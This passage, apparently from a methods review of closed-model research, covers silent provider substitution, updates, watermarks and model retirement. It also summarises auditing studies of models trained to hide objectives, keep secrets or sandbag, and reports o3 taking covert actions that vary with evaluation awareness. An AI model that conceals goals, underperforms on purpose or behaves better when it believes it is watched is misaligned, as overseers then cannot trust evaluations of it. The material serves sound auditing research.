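where p is the probability of the answer. This ratio is highest at p = 0.5. A prompt with p = 0.95 would need about five times as many answers to detect the same shift in log-odds. On a model that reasons first, p is the share of final verdicts, which the researcher can estimate from a pilot study.

### When a provider serves another model

A provider can also change the answers by serving a different model from the one it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that this saves money, since a smaller or quantised model needs less hardware. They tested how well outsiders could catch a provider that secretly used a quantised version of an open model:

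| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family and developer, but not reliably its size or precision |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and the quantised version 77.8% |
| Compare temperature-0 answers with a local copy | No exact matches in 100 queries to various providers |
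| Compare log-probabilities with a local copy | Sensitive to small changes, but requires the weights |

The classifier could tell unrelated models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, so substituting an unrelated model is much easier to detect than quantisation. The temperature-0 comparison fails because it produces false positives when honest providers use different hardware or software.

A provider can also hide a substitution by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a share s of them, the difference between the observed and promised distributions is proportional to s, and the MMD, a squared distance, is proportional to s². With 20 percent substitution, the MMD is only 4 percent of its value under full substitution, and Cai and colleagues found that the test then did no better than chance. The bias in an experiment shrinks only in proportion to s. If the cheaper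 model approves 20 percentage points fewer loans, using it for a fifth of the requests lowers the approval rate by 4 points.

*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a text-based test for this kind of partial substitution. The test scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had produced it, then looks for individual answers that remain unusual at every plausible temperature. Calculating these scores requires a copy of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

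The risk of substitution is greatest with unofficial resellers, which some researchers use to avoid high prices or regional restrictions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls these services "shadow APIs" and reports widespread substitution among those it audited. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A randomised experiment on that endpoint could still give a valid estimate of a prompt's effect, but the researcher would publish it as a finding about GPT-5.

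The paper recommends at least three separate test sessions before a study and treats an endpoint as suspect if its accuracy has a standard deviation above 5 percent. This threshold makes sense only for a large test. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 5 points.

Buying access directly from the developer avoids a reseller's incentive to substitute another model. Stronger assurance would require the provider to adopt trusted hardware, in which a processor certifies the software and weights it is running. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced throughput by less than 3 percent.

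### What developers have disclosed

Some of the best evidence of changes comes from developers. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable in ChatGPT. Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI attributed this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and that it reversed the update within four days. The label "GPT-4o" stayed the same. A researcher who measured flattery in ChatGPT that week could have obtained an accurate result that did not hold in the weeks before or after.

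In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, according to the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect from outside. If accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent on 16 percent of requests, the overall score would drop by only 4.8 points, and comparing 400 answers from before the fault with 400 from during it would detect the drop less than half the time.

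Such faults can also violate the assumption that requests are independent. If the service tends to send one account's requests to the same servers, one laboratory might receive almost no faulty answers and another might receive many. Both would have narrow confidence intervals, but their results would contradict each other.

System prompts can change without authorisation too. In 2025, xAI's Grok model ran with altered system prompts on the social network X three times. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. These incidents affected the version on X, so they don't show that xAI's API also changed.

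The disclosures cover only faults that someone noticed and a company chose to describe, so they can't be used to estimate how often changes occur. But they show that a model's name is not enough to identify what a researcher tested. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission and several US states took action. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

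### Watermarks on existing models

On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced in its release notes that text from three existing models, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, now carries a watermark on certain platforms. The notice gives no new model names, so a program written in October would run unchanged in November but could receive text with a different statistical pattern.

According to the notice, text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the request sets temperature, top-P or top-K to a non-default value. The notice doesn't explain how the watermark works, but all three settings control how the system samples tokens, which suggests that the watermark is applied during sampling and doesn't change the model's weights.

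Whether this would bias an experiment depends on the method. Gao and colleagues tested a scheme published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which secretly selects part of the vocabulary at each step and adds a fixed amount, 2.5 in their test, to those tokens' scores. In the earlier loan example, "Yes", "No" and "It" had scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gave "Yes" a probability of 67 percent. Adding 2.5 to the score of "No" alone lowers that probability to 18 percent, while adding it to "Yes" alone raises it to 96 percent.

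The watermarking scheme selects the favoured tokens according to the preceding text, so repeating the same prompt doesn't average out the bias. Two versions of a prompt could also lead the scheme to favour different tokens, and the researcher would then mistake the watermark's effect for an effect of the wording. Other schemes keep each token's average probability unchanged by replacing the random draw with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding text. Under these schemes, repeated answers may not be independent, so 400 answers could contain much less information than 400 independent draws.

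Researchers who saved answers from Opus 4.7 before November can check for such effects by collecting new answers to the same prompts and applying model equality testing, although a difference could also come from some other change since then. Sonnet 4.6 allows a better experiment, because a researcher can send half the requests at the default temperature of 1 and half at 0.99, in random order. Such a small change should hardly affect the answers, so a clear difference would point to the watermark. Finding no difference would prove little, since Anthropic says only that the second group "might not" carry the watermark.

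### An update between two conditions

Suppose a researcher sends 2,000 loan files with name A on Monday and 2,000 with name B on Friday, and the name has no effect. On Wednesday the provider updates the endpoint, and the approval rate rises from 50 to 56 percent for both names.

| Order of requests | Approval with name A | Approval with name B | Apparent effect of name A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on Monday, B on Friday | 50% | 56% | −6 points |
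| Both names on both days, in random order | 53% | 53% | 0 |

The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the first study would report a highly significant effect that doesn't exist. In the second study, the researcher interleaves the conditions throughout data collection, so the update raises both approval rates equally. Sending requests in small blocks that each contain every condition makes the balance nearly exact.

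Interleaving protects the comparison but doesn't reveal the update. If the name's effect was 8 points on Monday and 2 points on Friday, the study would report an average of 5 points, which was not the effect on either day. Plotting the estimated effect by day may expose the problem. Sentinel prompts, a fixed set that the researcher repeats throughout the study only to detect changes, can also expose it.

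Good sentinel prompts are ones on which the model is split between answers, for the reason given above. They should also cover the study's topics, because a new filter for cybersecurity requests may have no effect on questions about loans. Refusals, answer length and reasoning tokens are also worth tracking. GPT-4's change between March and June 2023 would have been obvious from the length of its answers alone.

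Sentinels can't replace interleaving because they often miss small shifts. With 400 answers before an update and 400 after, a researcher has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 10 points from a starting rate of 50 percent, but would miss a 6-point shift, like the one in the example, about 60 percent of the time. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Testing 20 sentinels separately every day at the 5 percent level will produce an average of one false alarm a day. The researcher should decide in advance how large a shift will count as a change and what to do with the data if one occurs.

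Researchers cannot interleave queries when they want to compare a model's behaviour on two dates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The provider could point that name to updated versions, so a single round of testing would have led to a conclusion that no longer held two months later.

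A study that adds a new condition later should repeat an old one alongside it, in case the model has changed. Suppose the approval rate was 50 percent under a neutral instruction in March and is 52 percent under a fair-lending instruction in June. The fair-lending instruction seems to raise approvals by 2 points. But if the neutral instruction gives 56 percent when repeated in June, the correct estimate is that the fair-lending instruction lowers approvals by 4 points.

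### Retired models and what to save

Once a model is retired, researchers can't run new comparisons with it. OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promises on its retirements page at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. The page doesn't explain the difference. Researchers planning a long study therefore can't count on six months' notice.

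| Model | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 will have been available for only about 14 months by its retirement. Academic peer review can take much of that time, so a reviewer may ask for an extra control that the researchers can no longer run. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but they have to arrange this with its sales team.

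Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the comparison in the study by Chen and colleagues. Users in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* compiled a list of shutdown dates, partly from an OpenAI email. OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and was due to shut down the June version on 23 October. It shut down both versions of GPT-3.5 in 2024.

Others can still check parts of it, because the team published its prompts and all the models' responses. A reader can rescore the code after removing the formatting marks, or count how often each version answered "composite". But readers can't use the archive to answer questions that require new model responses. Narayanan and Kapoor could test their 500 composite numbers only because the models were still available. An archive made for later readers should therefore include more controls than the original analysis needs, such as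 placebo edits, repeated runs and sentinel prompts.

Some earlier archives record a model's behaviour over time without testing a particular hypothesis. In March 2023, *ChatLog* (2023) began saving ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 fixed questions every day, along with a larger monthly set. Such records let later researchers look for changes that nobody suspected at the time.

A study should save everything sent and received, including failed requests and the model name given in each response, along with the random order of the conditions and the scoring code. It should also record software versions, because updating a package can change how the same script communicates with the model. For example, on 21 October 2026, Anthropic released new versions of its client software that use a new version of the API by default.

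Researchers should keep their own copies of everything needed to reproduce a study, including prompts. OpenAI is closing its service for storing reusable prompts, among other services, on 30 November 2026. After that, a study that gives only a system prompt's OpenAI identifier, and not its text, will be impossible to reproduce, even on another model.

Before a provider retires a model, researchers can run it and its likely successor on the same prompts, interleaving the requests. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o. If a study found that a name had an 8-point effect on GPT-4o and a later team finds a 2-point effect on Luna, the later team can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the models differ. A few thousand paired requests before 14 January would let researchers estimate the difference between the two models directly.

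## Tests that compare black-box with deeper access

Researchers can archive only a closed model's answers. To find out what weights, activations or training data would add, several studies have compared investigators who had different tools but the same question about a model. Many of these studies are auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. The first group knows what the flaw is, so it can score the second group's findings.

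### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, which gave it habits such as recommending bottled water too often. Finally, they trained it to conceal its objective when asked about it.

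Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

This result is weak evidence that API access was not enough. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a 25 percent chance that it would be the API team. Three successes out of three are compatible with any true success rate above 37 percent, and one failure with any rate below 95 percent, so both kinds of team could have had the same chance of success. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, and a team that finds documents about reward-model errors in the training data hardly needs the weights.

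This question would be hard to settle by recruiting more human teams. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. The researchers had AI agents play instead. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's activations) and a search of the training data found the objective in 13 percent of runs. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent.

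The team says the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. This agrees with the human result, but both results come from the same model, and the team also used this game to develop the agents.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on many more models in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods. Before this step, the copies trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts. The stricter method,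 which also penalised confessions, reduced this to about 2 percent.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 copies 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and set the system prompt. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
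| Raw text completion, many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefill, many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with prompts the agent wrote itself | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no weights or activations. In raw text completion, the model continues text that doesn't mark who is speaking. Having the model write the user's next message gets around the secrecy training in a similar way, because the model learned to keep secrets when writing as the assistant but not as the user.

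These methods worked only when a second model generated a wide range of prompts for them. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Most of the white-box tools instead read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. The comparison therefore partly reflects how well the team engineered each tool, and a white-box tool with more varied prompts might do better.

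On average, the white-box tools helped only on the easiest models:

| The model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Standard | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

The figures are negative because the tools distracted the agent. Access to activations didn't destroy information, since the agent could still chat with the model as before. But models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. A more capable investigator might ignore them, so the size of the loss is due more to Claude Haiku 4.5's limitations than to white-box access itself.

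White-box tools helped in some cases and not in others. On one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour through ordinary chat in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features, raised this to 8, because the labels pointed to AI governance and the agent then asked about it. But prefill and text completion with generated prompts each reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that was positive only towards Anthropic researchers. When the agent had this model generate the user's messages, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

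Outsiders can't apply the black-box result directly to the newest closed models. Claude Fable 5 rejects prefill, and an ordinary chat API doesn't let a researcher sample the user's turn or remove the conversation format. That leaves the tools in the first row of the table, which found the behaviour about a third of the time. Companies could enable the better methods without showing anyone their weights.

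### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also found that black-box methods did best. They trained one model to know a secret word, one to follow encoded instructions and one to assume the user's gender, and taught all three to deny this. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret with the help of each method.

Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" led to correct guesses of the user's gender and the encoded instructions more than 90 percent of the time. The secret word was much harder to obtain this way. White-box methods generally did better than reading the answers alone, but the improvement was smaller. According to the team, a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. The choice of question therefore matters for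 white-box methods too.

The way a model is trained to hide a secret can also skew these comparisons by making white-box methods look better than they are. In an earlier draft, the team trained the secret-word and gender models only on narrow data, which left unusually clear traces of the secrets in the activations. After they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, white-box methods lost this unrealistic advantage on the secret-word model. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of secret-word models, reported some success with both black-box and white-box methods.

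### Concealed underperformance

Sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose, is harder to catch because there may be no odd answer to find. It matters because companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game on this problem led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a password. One of these, Cedar, had 70 billion parameters and was trained to copy the answer probabilities of a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, so its mistakes were those of a real model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the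 investigators.

The blue team of investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought sandbagging was after each phase.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
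| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team was probably less confident than its reported probabilities suggest, because a sandbagging model counted as caught only if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more.

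The first phase combined black-box and white-box methods, so its scores can't be used to compare the two. The team's account of each method is more useful. Transcripts and prompts mostly misled the investigators. For example, they found Yew's mistakes suspicious, even though Yew was an exact functional copy of an ordinary small model, padded to look larger. Probes for deception correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results.

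They had some reason to doubt the probes. Double negatives triggered the probes on Baobab, a harmless model. Maple's scores looked high only because the investigators compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. On Oak, the probes gave no higher scores when the model was sandbagging than when the password unlocked its full ability.

The investigators got the best results by fine-tuning a model on one correct solution to a test question and checking whether its score on the whole test jumped. This fully restored Cedar's performance. It would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it. Training Oak on other tests had no such effect, so the team dropped its suspicion about Oak, which was correct.

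This method needs only a fine-tuning service, so the closure of OpenAI's will remove one of the few methods that worked in this game.

The test also raises false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test after the same treatment. Part of such a gain can come from selection, because the team kept the version of the model from the stage of training with the highest score. If a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly takes a 100-question test ten times, and its errors are independent, its best score will be about 8 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen version on new questions would remove this bias.

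In an earlier trial with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked. The investigators identified one of two sandbagging models, were moderately suspicious of the other, and did not wrongly flag any harmless ones. One of the sandbagging models had learned to underperform from explicit instructions and sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. Black-box methods may therefore detect models that sandbag clumsily but miss those that imitate a weaker model well. Nobody knows which kind, if either, ordinary training would produce.

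### Ordinary models and ordinary behaviour

All the games above used models trained to hide something. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in activations. White-box tools may find those traces and still be of little use on a model with no planted secret.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this using odd behaviours that CHIVE, their automated search for causes, had found in released open-weight models. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. The researchers knew the right answers because they had made the edits themselves.

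They tried sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe activations in ordinary language, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder. None of them improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The tools provided some relevant information. On the randomNum example, one tool's output described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading parameter names. In other cases the output missed the cause or suggested a wrong one. Most outputs described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but an automated judge found an explicit causal link between them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

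The study allowed methods that read activations but excluded those that change them, because changing activations could approximate the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Anyone with API access can also answer the study's question directly, by making the edit and sampling new responses. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers usually use activation-reading tools where no such check exists, and on more complex behaviour, such as code written to fool a grader. They still conclude that causal claims based on activation readings should count only as suggestive evidence.

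By changing a model's activations, researchers can answer a question that they cannot answer with prompts. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two small open models descriptions of moral conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent in a Gemma model and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent in a DeepSeek model. A search for explicit acknowledgements found them in only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses.

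The experiment needs only text up to this point. To locate the influence inside the model, the team used activation patching, which replaces some activations from a run under one prompt with those from a run under another. A substantial part of the influence passed through the activations at the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks.

### Editing o3's reasoning

Evaluation awareness can undermine even a well-designed black-box study, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) says that developers' own reports describe Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark speculating in their reasoning about tests. Apollo Research tests models for AI companies and argues for wider access, so it has a stake in the question.

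To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, the researcher has to change the awareness and keep the scenario fixed. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would not show this, because the model may mention tests mostly in artificial scenarios, and those scenarios may also offer less reason to misbehave.

Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI sold to the public. They edited its reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions:

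| Change to the reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% | +11.0 points |
| Insert thoughts about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% | −5.9 points |

Testing both directions rules out the explanation that o3 misbehaved more only because editing disturbed it, much as rewording a prompt changes some answers. If that were the cause, inserting text should also have raised the rate. The inserted text could still have worked by reminding the model of rules rather than by persuading it that it was in a test. A placebo edit, such as an equally long remark about rules in real use, would help separate these two explanations.

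Apollo Research's account doesn't include the number of runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting effects of this size, an experiment with independent runs would need about 190 runs per condition for the removal and about 760 per condition for the insertion. The result also comes from test scenarios, so it doesn't show how often o3 takes covert actions in ordinary use.

For this experiment, the researcher must read the model's raw reasoning to find remarks about tests, replace that reasoning, and have the model continue from the new version as if it had written it. A standard API does not allow any of these steps. A summary of the reasoning is not enough to find the remarks, and putting the new version in the user's message is not equivalent to having the model continue from it. A company could offer editable reasoning through an endpoint without releasing the weights, and anyone can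 run the experiment on an open-weight reasoning model.

### Awareness that a model doesn't put into words

Editing a model's written reasoning can't remove a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic looked for such suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model of early 2026, using probes and a tool that puts activations into words. The analysis found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent and stated awareness at 0.8 percent. In later work with a natural-language autoencoder, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness 16 percent of the time, although the model had never mentioned it.

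Researchers can build a probe of this kind from contrasting prompts. They record the activations h for prompts that look like tests and for similar prompts that look like real use, and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h | test) − mean(h | real use)

For a new conversation, the score v · h measures how far the model's activations point in the direction v. The researcher then picks a threshold above which a conversation counts as "aware".

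A rate as low as 6.5 percent is sensitive to false alarms. If a probe detects a share s of the aware cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If a probe alone had flagged the 6.5 percent, and it detects 90 percent of aware cases, the true share would be 6.2 percent with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent but only 1.8 percent with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Nobody can measure these error rates directly on a production model, because nobody has a set of conversations in which the model's unspoken suspicions are known. The double negatives in the sandbagging game show that a probe can respond to features of the wording that its makers did not intend it to detect. That game used specially trained models and a different kind of probe, so it shows that such errors are possible but not how often they occur in Mythos Preview.

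A correct reading would still leave open whether the suspicion affected behaviour. Steering can test this. The researcher subtracts the direction during the run,

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength, and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in this way in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, Apollo Research reports. This agrees with the o3 result and comes from models that nobody had specially trained to misbehave.

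Steering is also a compound treatment, because v contains every difference between the two sets of prompts. If the test prompts were also shorter or more dramatic, subtracting v would remove the model's response to those features too. Honesty-steered models in *AuditBench* made false confessions, which shows that steering can create behaviour as well as reveal it. A good control would subtract a vector of the same size built from an irrelevant contrast, much as a placebo edit controls for rewording.

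An outsider with only API access cannot read or suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but can make the test harder to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code for building its scenarios. The resulting conversations were harder to tell apart from real use, with the average realism score rising from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate at which the tested models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly.

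Awareness may have made little difference to this kind of cheating, or the tests may still have been too easy to recognise, so the models behaved as they do in any test. A black-box researcher can help distinguish these explanations by making the scenarios more realistic in steps and checking whether the cheating rate changes. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that this fails if the model still recognises every version as a test.

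## The dispute over giving external researchers deeper access

An outsider needs the company's permission to steer a closed model or edit its reasoning. In 2023, after OpenAI and Google released GPT-4 and PaLM 2 without their weights, two governance researchers in Oxford investigated how much access outside researchers needed.

### What researchers used and wanted in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, classified 66 papers on AI safety by who wrote them and how the authors reached the models they studied:

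| Authors | Own organisation's model | API | Open model | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Both together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the six papers that relied on an API alone, five evaluated a model's behaviour. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models follow people's intentions) or the 25 on interpretability relied on an API alone.

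The count doesn't show how much research the lack of access prevented, because it includes only studies that were carried out. It also started with publications from five AI organisations and added papers that cited those publications, which probably raises the share written by people with internal access.

Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviews give more direct evidence. Seven of the interviewees, all researchers based mainly at universities, said that access often determined whether they could do a project. One of them could not study how fine-tuning changes behaviour because they had no practical way to fine-tune a large model. The interviewees were not a random sample, so this proportion cannot be used to estimate how common the problem was among researchers.

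Eight interviewees complained about missing information, which can invalidate a causal conclusion even when the data are good. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of answers, but later learned from several sources that the model had never been trained this way. Another team declined to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT because it could not tell whether instruction training was the only difference between them.

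Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models. Researchers would also learn which model they were using and how the company had trained it. Bucknall and Trager left out access to weights and activations because they considered these too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature. One interviewee was fairly confident that no interpretability method of the time could support confident claims about safety.

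### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have much deeper access than a black-box API gives. Its clearest technical argument is about searching for inputs that make a model fail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change a single token in a 20-token prompt. An auditor who sees only text output has to try them one at a time, whereas an auditor with access to gradients can approximately rank them all with one calculation.

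Casper and colleagues also note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the result on the closed ones. This weakens their case somewhat, since outsiders can do the same without the company's help. But if a transferred attack fails, the auditor doesn't know whether the closed model is robust or merely different from the open one.

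Casper and colleagues' argument about ruling out problems is weaker. They suggest that if no classifier could tell conservative users from liberal ones by a model's activations, this would be stronger evidence than any set of sample answers that the model does not flatter users according to their politics. The logic is sound, but such classifiers would rarely fail, because a model given the statement "I am a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere. Finding the representation would not show that it affects the model's answers.

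Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part. They consider training data and training procedures poor substitutes for black-box access, since the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Black-box tests also reveal little proprietary information and can cover situations that have not yet arisen. The tests suit AI systems better than people, because managers who know that an auditor is testing their hiring decisions can misreport whom they would hire, whereas Cen and Alur say an AI system's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice.

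That last claim no longer holds for models that recognise tests, as the experiment with o3's edited reasoning showed. The rest of their argument still holds, and it conflicts with that of Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Both sides accept that queries are useful and that some audits need more. They disagree about the default. Cen and Alur would add access when a particular question requires it, and they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues fear that if black-box audits become normal, regulators will adopt them as the standard and the public will trust systems that nobody has examined properly.

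Evaluation awareness is now the main argument for deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), asks companies to give evaluators raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposes parity, meaning that if a company's own evaluators used a form of access, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. Parity would let outsiders check the company's results, but it wouldn't entitle them to forms of access the company's evaluators hadn't used, so a company could avoid sharing a tool by not using it in its own evaluations.

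### Three levels of access

"Black-box access" can mean anything from a public chatbot to an unreleased model without filters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it. It classes log-probabilities and fine-tuning as grey-box, so its grey-box level covers several methods that count as black-box under the broader definition used for commercial APIs.

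| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries before release, versions from different points in training, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, raw reasoning, a switch for the filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Unfiltered fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Methods behind the company's own evaluations | At least 20 business days |
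| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients, raw scores, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 goes well beyond a public API. An experimenter could send the same prompts with the filters on and off to separate the filters' effect from the model's. Versions from different points in training would help show which stage of training produced an effect. If changing an applicant's name shifts loan approvals by 2 points before safety training and by 8 points after it, that stage added 6 points, but a researcher who can query only the finished model can measure only the 8-point effect.

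With AL2, the experimenter could read the probability a model assigns to a verdict, train two copies on paired datasets, or use fine-tuning to check for concealed underperformance. Unfiltered fine-tuning matters because a company that screens the training data can change the comparison between the two copies. AL3 adds probes, steering and activation patching, so an evaluator could suppress activations linked to test awareness and measure what changes.

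OpenAI once offered much of AL2 to any paying customer, who could set GPT-4o's temperature, read its log-probabilities and fine-tune it on data that OpenAI screened. GPT-6 Astra offers none of these three features. Charnock and colleagues say that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. The access that OpenAI gave customers to GPT-4o supports the first of these claims.

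The levels leave out some things experimenters need. None of them includes a promise to keep a model version available after the evaluation, although Charnock and colleagues say stable access is important for replication. The levels also don't list the ability to edit a model's reasoning, which made the o3 experiment possible.

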